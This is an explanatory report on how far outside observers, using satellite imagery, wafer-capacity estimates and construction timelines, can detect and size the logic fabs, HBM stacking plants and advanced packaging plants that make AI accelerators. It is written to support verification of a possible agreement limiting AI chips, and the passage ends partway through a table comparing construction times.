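# How observable advanced packaging plants are compared with leading-edge logic fabs

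## What the three kinds of plant do and what an observer has to establish

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models, and making one takes several kinds of factory. A logic fab prints the processor's circuits on silicon wafers. A stacking plant turns memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. An advanced packaging plant joins the processor and the HBM into one package. The memory chips come from a fourth kind of factory, the memory fab, which also makes memory for phones, laptops and ordinary servers.

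Packaging used to mean little more than putting a finished chip into a protective case with metal contacts. For accelerators, it now means coating, plating, grinding and bonding whole wafers to tolerances of a few micrometres, in buildings that can look much like fabs. An observer trying to find and monitor accelerator production from outside has to know which work happens in which building.

### One accelerator, from blank wafer to finished package

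For example, the electronics trade publication I-Connect007 reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the B100, B200 and GB200 products each contain two large compute dies (a die is one chip cut from a wafer) and eight stacks of HBM3e memory. Each stack has eight or twelve memory dies on top of a base die. With twelve-high stacks, one accelerator holds 96 memory dies, eight base dies and two compute dies, for a total of 106 pieces of silicon, not counting the layer that connects them.

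Logic fabs make processor dies on silicon wafers, which start as blank discs 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it (lithography), etch along the pattern, deposit new material and polish the surface flat, then repeat the process to build up layers. "Leading-edge" fabs make the newest generations of chip and generally use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest layers. The fab builds the transistors first, then the metal wiring that links them. Engineers call the wiring stage the "back end of line", which can mislead anyone reading permits or job advertisements, because "back-end" alone usually refers to a later stage. SK hynix, the South Korean memory maker, follows the usual definition, in which front-end work makes wafers and engraves circuits on them, and back-end work packages and tests the chips.

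A finished processor wafer still has to be packaged before it becomes part of an accelerator, sometimes far from the fab. In *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, Saleem (2026) reported in July that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, had made some of the first GB300 chips in Arizona and was still flying them to Taiwan for packaging. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*, every Blackwell die from the Arizona fab is sent to Taiwan for packaging, and nobody makes or packages HBM in the United States.

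A memory fab prints DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, with much the same kinds of machine as a logic fab. For HBM, it adds through-silicon vias, which are metal-filled holes that carry signals vertically through a chip. According to Hsu's *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (2025), a presentation for the market research firm TrendForce, all HBM suppliers form the vias after the transistors and before the wiring. In SK hynix's description of the process, a hard mask marks where the holes go, and a dry etch cuts deep trenches there. The fab lines the trenches with insulating oxide and a thin barrier metal, fills them with copper by electroplating, and polishes the surface until copper remains only in the holes. Then it lays the wiring on top. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a conference talk, gives a figure of more than 20,000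 vias for the newer HBM4 generation.

The stack's base die, which carries the circuits for exchanging data with the processor, often comes from somewhere else. According to Hsu, SK hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, Samsung makes them in its own logic business, and Micron makes them at its fab in Hiroshima. A logic fab can therefore make both an accelerator's processor and the bottom layer of each of its memory stacks.

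The stacking plant, which comes next, forms solder bumps on the front of each memory wafer and glues the wafer face down to a carrier, because it would warp on its own once thinned. The plant then grinds down the back, forms a second set of bumps there, releases the carrier and cuts the wafer into chips. It stacks the chips on the base wafer and bonds them, either by pressing each layer with heat or by melting all the bumps in a stack at once. It then protects the stacks with moulding compound, grinds them a last time and cuts the base wafer into finished stacks. According to Hsu, a sixteen-high HBM4 stack has memory chips 20 to 25 micrometres thick, gaps of about 5 micrometres and a total height limit of 775 micrometres. That limit is roughly the thickness of one ordinary wafer before grinding.

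ServeTheHome reports that SK hynix tests each stack before shipping it, because a defective stack found later wastes costly space on the interposer.

The stacking plant can be far from the memory fab. SK hynix broke ground on one in West Lafayette, Indiana, in August 2026. It plans to bring in DRAM wafers from South Korea and do the stacking there, with a cleanroom by October 2028 and volume production in the second half of 2029 (Lilly, 2026, *SK Hynix Begins $4B US Plant To Feed Insatiable AI Chip Demand*). In *SK & Project Overview*, the company tells local residents that stacking takes a fifth as many process steps as front-end production, with lower chemical use as well. The company was reassuring its neighbours, and a fifth of the steps does not mean a fifth of the floor space or electricity, but the figure is a useful first measure of how much stacking differs from making the chips.

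The packaging plant joins the processor and memory. TSMC's method is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, and other firms have equivalents. The "wafer" in the name is a wafer of interposers, thin wiring layers with connections too dense for an ordinary circuit board. SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate)* sets out the order of work. Machines bond the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side onto the interposer, then attach the assembly to a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects to the server's circuit board. Encapsulation, cooling parts and tests complete the package. TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* calls this a "chip-last" process because the interposer is made before any expensive chips are bonded to it. Trade documents also use the term "2.5D packaging", which *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) defines by the separate interposer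 between chips and substrate.

CoWoS comes in three versions, and the version affects what a packaging plant has to contain. According to TSMC's *CoWoS®*, CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer, up to about 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with polymer and copper. CoWoS-L, the version for larger packages, uses a moulded layer with small silicon bridges embedded where the wiring has to be densest. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, CoWoS-L has been in production at 3.5 times the exposure area since 2024, and the company expects to qualify a version at 5.5 times in 2026.

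### Where packaging turns into fab work

The sequence of buildings is less tidy than this suggests. A CoWoS-S interposer is a piece of silicon with through-silicon vias and copper wiring, so making one requires lithography, etching and plating on wafers in a cleanroom, but not a leading-edge fab. According to AnandTech's *3DFabric*, an older account of TSMC's range, the interposer is usually made on a 65-nanometre or similar process, a generation that was new around 2006, and can come from another manufacturer. *Development of silicon interposer* (2022) describes how a group working on a low-radioactivity light detector made a prototype ten centimetres square using ten processes, including photolithography, deep etching and temporary bonding. Making one prototype is very different from making thousands of wafers a month, but the kinds of step are recognisably the same.

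CoWoS-R also needs lithography, but much coarser. Its finest copper lines are 2 micrometres wide, by TSMC's figures, while the finest wiring in a leading-edge processor is more than a hundred times narrower. Finding lithography machines in a building therefore does little to show which kind of plant it is. But no packaging step needs an EUV machine, so a building that has them is a logic fab, a memory fab or a research site.

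Company terms do not help much in classifying plants. TSMC classes CoWoS as back-end technology and SoIC, its method for bonding dies directly on top of one another, as front-end. Yet when it opened Advanced Backend Fab 6, TSMC (2023) described the plant as an all-in-one site that integrates front-end and back-end processes with testing. The company has since widened its definition of the foundry business to include packaging, testing and making lithography masks.

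Firms also split the steps between them in different ways. HBM makers tend to leave the bumping of base dies to the foundry that made them or to a CoWoS provider, according to Hsu, so part of the stacking plant's work happens at another company's site. In June 2026 TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging and testing company, to expand advanced packaging in the United States, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reported. TSMC will buy packaging and testing services from Amkor under the agreement, according to Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026). TSMC also plans two packaging facilities of its own in the country.

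"Packaging plant" is therefore a poor label to search for, and it is better to ask which steps a building can carry out. A building that can mount HBM and processors together on an interposer does CoWoS-class work, whatever it is called.

### Cleanrooms and their classes

All of these buildings contain cleanrooms, because a speck of dust on a wafer can ruin a chip. The international standard is ISO 14644-1, *Cleanrooms and associated controlled environments* (2015), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2021. It defines a cleanroom as a room designed, built and operated to control how particles enter, form and remain inside, with a specified class for the concentration of particles in the air.

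Classes run from 1 to 9, and a lower number means cleaner air. The number is easiest to read as a power of ten: Class 5 allows 10<sup>5</sup>, or 100,000, particles of 0.1 micrometres or larger in a cubic metre. For a larger particle size *D*, in micrometres, the limit in Class *N* is close to

10<sup>*N*</sup> × (0.1 / *D*)<sup>2.08</sup>

which for Class 5 and half a micrometre gives about 3,520. Each step up the scale allows ten times as many particles.

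| ISO class | Particles of 0.1 µm or larger, per m³ | Particles of 0.5 µm or larger, per m³ | Particles of 5 µm or larger, per m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 35 | no limit given |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3,520 | no limit given |
| 7 | no limit given | 352,000 | 2,930 |

A full ISO cleanroom designation must include the class number, the particle size and the state of the room: as built and empty, at rest with equipment running but no people, or in operation. A room that meets Class 5 while empty may not meet it with a full shift at work. The standard also allows for clean zones inside a cleanroom. Modern fabs rely heavily on these, carrying wafers in sealed pods and keeping the cleanest air inside the machines, so the air at the wafer can be cleaner than the room's class indicates. An outside observer can't sample the indoor air that the class describes, but can see the air-handling equipment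 that keeps it clean.

### Four questions

Calling a plant "observable" can mean four different things: that an outsider can tell whether it exists, what kind of plant it is, how much it can make, or whether it has changed since someone last checked.

The parties to an agreement limiting AI chips would need the first two answers to know which sites to watch. The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It suggest starting with HBM production, logic dies and later steps such as packaging and testing. The parties would need the third answer to compare a plant's possible output with what they had allowed, and the fourth because a plant that made phone parts last year may be making accelerators now.

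Good evidence on one of these questions can be worthless on the next, as TSMC's Advanced Backend Fab 6 shows. TSMC publishes the plant's street address, along with those of Advanced Backend Fabs 5, 7 and 8, and the name indicates the general kind of plant. When it opened, TSMC estimated its capacity at more than a million 12-inch wafer equivalents a year, or about 83,000 a month. But that figure covers several technologies, including SoIC, CoWoS and InFO, which is used for smartphone chips, and TSMC advertises that it can shift capacity among them. The same million wafers could therefore mean a very large number of accelerators or none, and a shift from one to the other would happen indoors, out of an outside observer's sight.

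Capacity is also hard to compare across the three kinds of plant. It is usually measured in wafers per month, but the wafers hold processors in a logic fab, memory in a stacking plant, and interposers with chips on top in a packaging plant. Two plants with the same figure may do very different amounts of work and contribute to very different numbers of accelerators.

An undeclared plant is harder to assess at every stage. The observer has no address list to start from and has to work from signatures, meaning anything measurable from outside that reveals a plant's presence, type or activity.

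### What satellites record

Many signatures first appear in satellite images, which come in three basic types. The most important measure for each type is resolution, the size of the smallest patch of ground that the sensor records separately. An object generally has to cover several patches before an analyst can identify it.

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. The best commercial images resolve about 30 centimetres, enough to pick out large cooling units on a roof or lorries at a loading dock. Europe's free Sentinel-2 images resolve 10 metres, enough to show a field turning into a building site but not much detail of the building.

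Radar satellites send microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Metal and sharp corners return strong echoes, while smooth surfaces such as calm water bounce the pulse away and look dark. The images take practice to read. They are most useful for comparing two passes over the same place, which can reveal new structures and, in good conditions, ground movement of a centimetre or less.

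Thermal satellites record the heat that surfaces give off as infrared radiation. They can measure the temperature of a roof, a cooling tower or a pond by day or night, but not through cloud. Like the other two types of satellite, they can't see through a roof, so they detect the machines underneath only by the heat that reaches the outside.

The table applies typical resolutions to the 14.3-hectare base area of Advanced Backend Fab 6. The last column divides that area by the size of one patch in the free images.

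| Sensor | Free public images | Finest commercial images | Patches covering the site, free images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | 10 m (Sentinel-2) | about 0.3 m | 1,430 |
| Radar | about 5 by 20 m (Sentinel-1) | about 0.25 to 0.5 m | 1,430 |
| Thermal | 100 m (Landsat 8 and 9) | about 3.5 m (HotSat-1, which worked for some six months in 2023) | 14 |

Fourteen temperature readings are very few for a whole site, and some will cover areas that are partly car park. At a resolution of 3.5 metres, the same site would give nearly 12,000 readings, enough to separate one warm building from its neighbour.

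## How large a plant a serious violation would need

A plant's size partly determines whether a satellite's few thermal readings are enough to pick it out. The size a violator would need depends on how many accelerators it would want and how many wafers each kind of plant would have to process to make them.

The reference case is a producer that makes one million accelerators a year outside an agreement. Each accelerator has two processor dies, both as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure (the reticle limit), and eight HBM stacks of twelve memory dies each. Every year the producer needs two million working processor dies, eight million stacks containing 96 million memory dies, and one million interposers to mount them on.

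These figures match Nvidia's 2026 product, Rubin, which Nvidia describes as having two compute dies at the reticle limit and up to 288 gigabytes of HBM4 in twelve-high stacks. *Vera Rubin*, an analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists eight stacks, so each of the 96 memory dies holds three gigabytes. Nvidia says the earlier Blackwell Ultra also has two reticle-sized dies and 288 gigabytes of memory. The reference case omits the smaller chiplets that handle Rubin's links to other chips, so it slightly understates the amount of silicon in a Rubin.

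### How many pieces fit on a wafer

Wafers are round and dies are rectangular, so some silicon at the rim always goes to waste. A standard estimate of the number of whole dies on a wafer is

*N* = π*d*²/4*S* − π*d*/√(2*S*)

where *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *S* is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second term corrects for the rim. It divides the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die, which gives roughly the number of dies that the edge cuts through.

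For the processor, 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors with 40X the performance* puts the reticle limit at 858 square millimetres and the area TSMC uses at 830. With *d* = 300 and *S* = 830, the first term is 70,686 ÷ 830, or 85.2, and the second is 942.5 ÷ 40.7, or 23.1. The difference is 62 dies per wafer. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the technical notes behind a research group's estimates of AI chip production, excludes a 3-millimetre ring at the edge of the wafer, which would reduce the count to 59.

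Epoch AI uses a standard footprint of 11 by 11 millimetres for an HBM stack. If each memory die is the same size, *S* = 121 and the formula gives 584.2 − 60.6, or 523 whole dies per wafer.

The interposer is much larger because it has to hold two processor dies, which cover 1,660 square millimetres, and eight stacks, which cover 968, for a total of 2,628 before any gaps. 3DTested gives 2,831 square millimetres as the largest interposer in use when Nvidia's B200 came out, and lists the B200 among the products that use it. At that size, the formula gives 25.0 − 12.5, or 12 interposers per wafer.

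The formula underestimates how many pieces this big fit on a wafer. A square interposer of 2,831 square millimetres measures 53.2 millimetres on each side, and sixteen fit on a wafer in three rows of four, with a row of two above and another below. The table compares the formula with direct layouts like this one for three sizes of square interposer, with the outer 3 millimetres of the wafer left empty.

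| Interposer size | Area, mm² | Per wafer, by formula | Per wafer, in straight rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times the reticle limit | 2,831 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 times | 3,432 | 9 | 12 |
| 5.5 times | 4,719 | 5 | 9 |

Rubin probably belongs in the middle row. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* gives its size as four reticles, citing an analyst's post rather than Nvidia. Packages of the size in the bottom row are already in production. Li (2026), in *Chips*, reports that a TSMC vice-president announced volume production of 5.5-reticle packages in August. The reference case uses 12 interposers per wafer, with a range of 9 to 16.

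### Allowing for failures

Some of the pieces on every wafer don't work. The yield is the share that do, and the calculation needs a yield for each kind of plant.

Epoch AI puts the yield of processor dies at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, and lower for larger dies because they are more likely to contain a flaw. Designers recover some of the loss by building spare parts into the die. Nvidia's Vera processor has 91 cores and uses 88, according to Chu and colleagues, so a die with a flaw in one core can still be sold. The reference case assumes a 70% yield.

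Packaging fails much less often. Epoch AI uses yields of 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S and somewhat lower yields for the newer CoWoS-L. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* that TSMC's CoWoS yields had passed 98% by May. The reference case assumes 98%, with a range of 95% to 99%. A failed package also destroys the two good processors and eight good stacks inside it, so this yield affects how many wafers all three plants must process.

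The HBM yield of 70%, with a range from 50% to 90%, is the weakest number in the calculation because it is an assumption with no published figure behind it. It covers both faulty memory dies and failed stacks. Losses multiply with each join in a stack. If each of the twelve joins succeeds 99% of the time, 89% of stacks come out whole. At 97% per join, 69% do, and at 95%, only 54% do. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) named yield and customers' certification of the product as the two things holding back supply in the near term.

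### Wafers per month

Dividing the number of good pieces by the number that each wafer provides gives the annual total:

- Processor wafers: 2,000,000 ÷ (62 × 0.70 × 0.98) ≈ 47,000
- Interposer wafers: 1,000,000 ÷ (12 × 0.98) ≈ 85,000
- Memory wafers: 96,000,000 ÷ (523 × 0.70 × 0.98) ≈ 268,000

The next table converts these to months. Each range has all the best assumptions for a plant at one end and all the worst at the other.

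| Plant | One million accelerators a year | Range | One hundred thousand a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic fab | 3,900 wafers a month | 3,200–5,700 | 390 |
| Packaging plant | 7,100 | 5,300–9,700 | 710 |
| Stacking plant | 22,300 | 17,200–32,200 | 2,230 |

The stacking plant also has to handle about 1,900 wafers of base dies a month, if they fail at the same rate.

The packaging plant handles 1.8 times as many wafers as the logic fab, and the stacking plant handles 5.7 times as many. The stacking plant handles more wafers than the logic fab across the whole range, but the packaging plant may not. If sixteen interposers fit on a wafer and only half the processor dies work, one processor wafer supplies 15.5 accelerators and one interposer wafer supplies about 16, so the packaging plant and the logic fab handle about the same number of wafers.

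Epoch AI's estimates of real production in 2025 support the same conclusion. The four largest designers of accelerators (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 10% of roughly 3.8 million advanced logic wafers, or about 380,000. They also used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, or around 560,000 wafers. They therefore used about 1.5 CoWoS wafers for each logic wafer, across a mix of chips that included older and smaller designs.

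The stacking plant would process more wafers than the logic fab, but that does not necessarily mean more work. By SK hynix's figure, stacking takes a fifth as many process steps as front-end production, so 22,300 stacked wafers would be equivalent to about 4,500 wafers going through a memory fab. That is close to the logic fab's 3,900 wafers, and a leading-edge processor probably takes more steps than a memory chip. Measured by process steps, the stacking plant's workload is therefore no larger than the logic fab's and may well be smaller.

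Prices allow a rough comparison between the packaging plant and the fab. Epoch AI's model uses $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer and $20,000 for a 3-nanometre processor wafer. At those prices, the reference case involves about $1.4 billion of packaging and $0.9 billion of processor wafers a year. Prices include materials and profit, so they do not measure factory work directly, but they give no reason to expect the packaging plant to be much smaller than the fab.

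### Comparison with world capacity

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, and outside estimates for 2026 differ by more than half. Epoch AI, drawing on trade reports, uses 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the end of the year. The Japanese bank Mizuho raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites institutional investors who put TSMC's capacity at 120,000 to 140,000, an estimate first published in Taiwan's Economic Daily News. Outside packaging companies would add another 50,000 to 60,000, bringing the industry's total close to 200,000.

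Older forecasts are lower. In June 2025 the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES expected 1.313 million CoWoS and similar wafers worldwide in 2026, an average of 109,000 a month. It expected 88,000 a month from TSMC by the end of that year.

TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 50% HBM Capacity Surge in 2026, Spotlight on HBM4* (2025) cites a report in the South Korean newspaper ETNews that Samsung planned to raise its HBM capacity from 170,000 wafers a month to about 250,000 by the end of 2026. ETNews put SK hynix's capacity at 160,000 to 170,000 in late 2025. Two months earlier, TrendForce's own analysts had estimated it at 150,000 and called SK hynix the leader, so even the ranking of the two companies depends on the source.

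| Capacity | Source of the estimate | Wafers a month | Share taken by the reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC CoWoS, end of 2026 | Epoch AI | 90,000–110,000 | 6–8% |
| TSMC CoWoS, 2026 | Mizuho, in TechNews | 140,000 | 5% |
| All CoWoS-class, 2026 | Investors, in TrendForce | nearly 200,000 | 4% |
| All CoWoS-class, 2026 | DIGITIMES | 109,000 | 6–7% |
| Samsung HBM, end of 2026 | ETNews, in TrendForce | 250,000 | 9% |
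| SK hynix HBM, late 2025 | ETNews, in TrendForce | 160,000–170,000 | 13–14% |

The capacity of Micron, the third HBM maker, is harder to estimate. Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* reported a TrendForce forecast of about 20,000 wafers a month for 2024, and Micron has expanded since. Adding that forecast to the Korean companies' figures gives a world total of at least 430,000 wafers a month, so the reference case would take about 5% of the total or slightly less.

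Leading-edge logic is a much bigger industry than advanced packaging. According to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026), TSMC alone could reach 180,000 3-nanometre wafers a month early in the fourth quarter of 2026, with 2-nanometre output approaching 100,000 a month by the end of the year. The reference case needs 1.4% of that combined output.

That difference matters to an observer because extra production is easier to hide in a larger industry. In a shorter account of the same research, which assumes a longer delay between fab and sale, Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Phones, laptops and ordinary servers use most of the rest, so a few thousand extra processor wafers would be a small change in a fab's normal business. Hiding 7,100 wafers a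 month on CoWoS lines would be harder because those lines do much less unrelated work.

Individual plants give a better sense of scale than world totals. Amkor's site in Peoria, Arizona, should process about 14,500 wafers a month when complete, according to NIST's *Amkor Technology, Inc. (Arizona)*, a US government page on the subsidised packaging plant. The reference case would need half of that capacity, or about a twelfth of what TSMC announced for Advanced Backend Fab 6. For memory, SK hynix's new M15X fab was due to start at around 10,000 wafers a month, less than half of what the reference case needs. These capacity ratios don't translate directly into floor area, because floor area per wafer differs between kinds of plant.

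A million accelerators is also small compared with lawful production. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*, cites an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS that Nvidia would need 678,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, eight times the number in the reference case.

### The assumptions that matter most

No single assumption dominates within the stated ranges. Across its range, processor yield changes the number of wafers needed at the logic fab by a factor of 1.7. HBM yield changes the number needed at the stacking plant by a factor of 1.8, and the number of interposers per wafer has an equally large effect at the packaging plant. Packaging yield affects all three plants, but changes the wafers needed by only 4% as long as it stays near TSMC's level. A less experienced producer with a packaging yield of 80% would need over a fifth more wafers at every plant.

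Package size could move furthest beyond its range. TrendForce's *TSMC Advanced Packaging CapEx Projected to Grow 24% CAGR in 2025–27* (2026) describes TSMC's plan to replace round wafers with square carriers 310 millimetres across, which would raise the number of chips on each from four to between nine and twelve. If a violator copied a package so large that only four fit on a wafer, a million accelerators would take 21,300 interposer wafers a month, three times the reference case. Switching to square carriers would lower the number needed for the same output. An observer therefore learns little from a capacity figure in wafers without also knowing the package size.

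The choice of accelerator can matter even more. Huawei's Ascend 910B has four HBM stacks, so a million of them would need half as many stacks as the reference case. Chips with the same number of large dies and HBM stacks can also differ greatly in performance. For example, Chu and colleagues put Rubin's speed at 3.5 times that of the Blackwell GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic and 1.6 times in 16-bit. Matching a million GB200s would therefore take about 286,000 Rubins in 4-bit arithmetic or 625,000 in 16-bit. At twelve interposers per wafer, that would require a packaging plant with a capacity of 2,000 or 4,400 wafers a month, respectively.

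### Why there is no agreed threshold

No agreement limiting AI chips is in force, so no body has had to decide how many undeclared accelerators would make a violation serious. Negotiators would find it hard to settle on a number, partly because a limit on the number of chips allows more computing power as chips get faster, and a limit on computing power depends on the arithmetic used to measure it.

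The number of hidden chips that would make a violation serious also depends on the agreement's purpose and on how much production remains lawful. The threshold is much lower if the agreement is meant to stop anyone from training one very powerful model than if it is meant to preserve a rough balance between states. While Nvidia alone packages several million accelerators a year, a hidden hundred thousand adds little to the world's supply, but if an agreement had halted that production, they could be a decisive advantage.

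An annual production figure doesn't account for how long a plant runs. A plant making 100,000 accelerators a year would produce 500,000 in five years if it went undetected, but the observer would also have five years to find it. A threshold on the accumulated stock would treat that plant the same as one five times its size running for one year, although the smaller plant would be much harder to see.

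At first, the plant shrinks in proportion to the threshold. At 100,000 accelerators a year, the packaging plant would handle about one interposer wafer an hour, working around the clock. The logic fab would start thirteen wafers a day, and the stacking plant would process three an hour. The whole packaging operation would fill about a twentieth of Amkor's planned capacity in Peoria. A smaller violation is also easier to hide after the chips leave the factory, because they draw less power in total. A million Rubins running at their maximum of 2,300 watts would draw 2.3 gigawatts before cooling, and a hundred thousand would draw 230 megawatts.

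A packaging plant can shrink only so far, because it needs at least one machine for every step. At 10,000 accelerators a year it would process two or three wafers a day, and most of its machines could sit idle much of the time. The same limit applies to the logic fab and its EUV machines. Cutting output tenfold therefore may not make the building ten times smaller, especially when output is already low.

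These sizes also assume that the producer makes everything within the year, but it could use stockpiled HBM instead of building a stacking plant. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung exported about seven million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before American export controls took effect. At eight stacks each, that would be enough for 875,000 accelerators, although the stacks were probably an older type with less than half the capacity of Rubin's. A producer with a stockpile that large could run for most of a year without a stacking plant, but would still need somewhere to package the chips.

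## Spotting a plant while it is being built

A producer with no suitable building has to construct one, and the site is uncovered for a year or more. This is the only time an observer can see the foundations and floors, which the finished building will cover. Builders follow the same steps in roughly the same order for logic fabs, stacking plants and packaging plants, and the early stages look much alike from above.

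### From bare ground to first tools

Work starts with clearing and levelling. TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, was undeveloped desert when the company bought its 1,129 acres (457 hectares) in December 2020, according to NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024), a review of a plan to subsidise equipment for three fabs there. TSMC then added a concrete stormwater channel more than 90 metres wide at its widest, and three new main roads were built. Even free satellite images would show changes of that size, but those changes alone wouldn't identify the site as a fab, because a warehouse park there would also need drains and roads.

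Land area does not distinguish the two kinds of plant either. TSMC's Fab 22, a logic site in Kaohsiung in southern Taiwan, covers about 79 hectares, according to a copy of the company's announcement on SemiWiki. Its five phases are in effect separate fabs of about 16 hectares each. The second stage of TSMC's packaging site at Chiayi, also in southern Taiwan, covers 90 hectares, which TrendForce says is enough for about six plants, or 15 hectares each.

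The first real difference is in the foundations. Leading-edge lithography machines tolerate very little vibration, so builders usually set a logic fab on thick slabs and many piles. The fab also usually has a perforated concrete floor that lets air flow down out of the cleanroom. Most packaging machines are less sensitive to vibration, so their floors can be lighter. A sharp commercial image might show the perforated floor during the few weeks before the upper structure hides it. The floor is a useful but unreliable clue, because a packaging plant that prints fine wiring may have a similar one.

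The frame and roof follow. According to TrendForce, TSMC celebrated the completion of the structure at Fab 22's second phase in March 2025 and had moved in the equipment by August. Observers had very little time between those dates to see inside from above.

Utility buildings go up around a fab's main building. NIST's assessment lists a water treatment centre, a central utility plant, an electrical building, chemical delivery buildings, a specialty gas system and a hazardous waste building. Two outside gas suppliers were building their own plants at the western end of the site, and the local power company planned a bank of 78 backup generators. A stacking plant needs some of the same facilities. SK hynix's *Construction Plans*, a page for residents of West Lafayette, lists permits for air emissions and for a wastewater treatment facility. The two kinds of plant therefore differ mainly in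 how much supporting infrastructure they need, and the difference shrinks at a site with several fabs, because later fabs share warehouses and other buildings with the first.

Production machines, which the industry calls tools, arrive last. Their delivery matters most for predicting when production will start, but it is the hardest stage to see from orbit. According to NIST's assessment, each Arizona fab is expected to have about 1,000 tools, with eight lorries a day delivering tools and seventeen delivering everything else, and three lorries can carry a tool set from the warehouse. If that means three loads per tool, filling one fab takes 3,000 loads, or 375 days at eight a day. Eight extra lorries are hard to notice at a busy building site, and the tools are out of sight once indoors.

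### Reading a dated series of images

A single image of a building site shows little more than that construction is under way. A series of images can show when each stage happened, because each stage changes the site and the image dates bracket the change. If the last clear image without a roof is from 3 May and the first with one is from 18 May, the builders put the roof on between those dates. The precision depends on the time between usable images, not on how sharp they are.

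The Sentinel-2 satellites pass over most places about every five days. Living plants reflect near-infrared light strongly and absorb red light, so analysts often track a vegetation index:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

A green field might score 0.7 on a vegetation index and bare soil 0.15. A 15-hectare site covers 1,500 pixels of a Sentinel-2 image. If the index falls across a rectangle of that size and does not recover the following spring, someone has probably stripped the ground rather than harvested a crop. The method works better in Indiana than in the Arizona desert, where there is little vegetation to lose and the observer has to look for changes in brightness and new straight edges instead.

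Once the frame is up, an observer can calculate its height from its shadow. For a shadow of length *L* on level ground, with the sun at an angle *θ* above the horizon, the height is *L* × tan *θ*. With the sun at 40 degrees, a 36-metre shadow means a building about 30 metres tall. Mismeasuring the shadow by one pixel changes that height by more than 8 metres in a Sentinel-2 image, but by only about 25 centimetres in a commercial image with a resolution of 30 centimetres. Free images are good enough to find a site and date the stages of construction, so the observer can save the expensive ones for weeks when finer measurements matter.

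Radar can image the site when cloud blocks optical satellites. A levelled site looks dark in radar images and brightens as the steel frame goes up. Analysts can also compare the fine structure of two echoes taken from the same orbit. Where nothing on the ground has moved, the echoes match closely, which is called high coherence. Earthmoving destroys the match, so coherence stays low while machines work outside and recovers when the exterior is finished. Growing crops also lower coherence, so on farmland the start of work may not stand out, but the recovery should.

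After that, both kinds of satellite show a finished shell, and fitting out the inside can take a year or longer with few visible changes.

An image series can also date the start of construction better than a company's groundbreaking ceremony can. According to Purdue University's *SK hynix breaks ground on $4 billion advanced packaging production facility*, the ceremony in West Lafayette took place on August 27, 2026. But SK hynix says local authorities approved the permit for mass grading on September 3, 2025, so earthmoving could have begun at any time in the year between.

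### Are packaging plants quicker to build?

People often say that packaging plants take much less time to build than fabs. The best test of this claim is TSMC, which has recently built both in Taiwan.

The logic fab's dates are fairly clear. TSMC began building Fab 22 in October 2022, and the first tools arrived on November 26, 2024, according to Taiwan News. Focus Taiwan reported that volume production of 2-nanometre chips began in the fourth quarter of 2025, mainly at Fab 22.

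The timeline at Chiayi is harder to establish. TSMC started building the first plant in May 2024 and stopped in early June after workers found what looked like an archaeological site, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC suspends CoWoS fab construction because of archeological findings*. The company then proposed to go ahead with the second plant instead. In January 2026, TrendForce, citing Taiwanese press reports, said that this Plant 2 had begun installing equipment in the second half of 2025, and that Plant 1 would follow in 2026 and reach mass production in 2027. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* says that mass production began in June 2026 and that both plants had started. AsiaOne's *TSMC to add 2 advanced chip packaging plants in Chiayi* (2026) quotes Taiwan's science minister as saying one plant had started and the other would soon. The minister's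 account fits TrendForce's schedule better, so the table treats only Plant 2 as producing.

| Plant | Kind and country | Start of work | First tools | Volume production | Months from start to volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | Logic, US | April 2021 | Before April 2024 | First half of 2025 | 45–50 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Logic, US | February 2022 | Due fourth quarter of 2026 | Due 2028 | 71–82 |
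| TSMC Fab 22, first phase | Logic, Taiwan | October 2022 | November 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36–38 |
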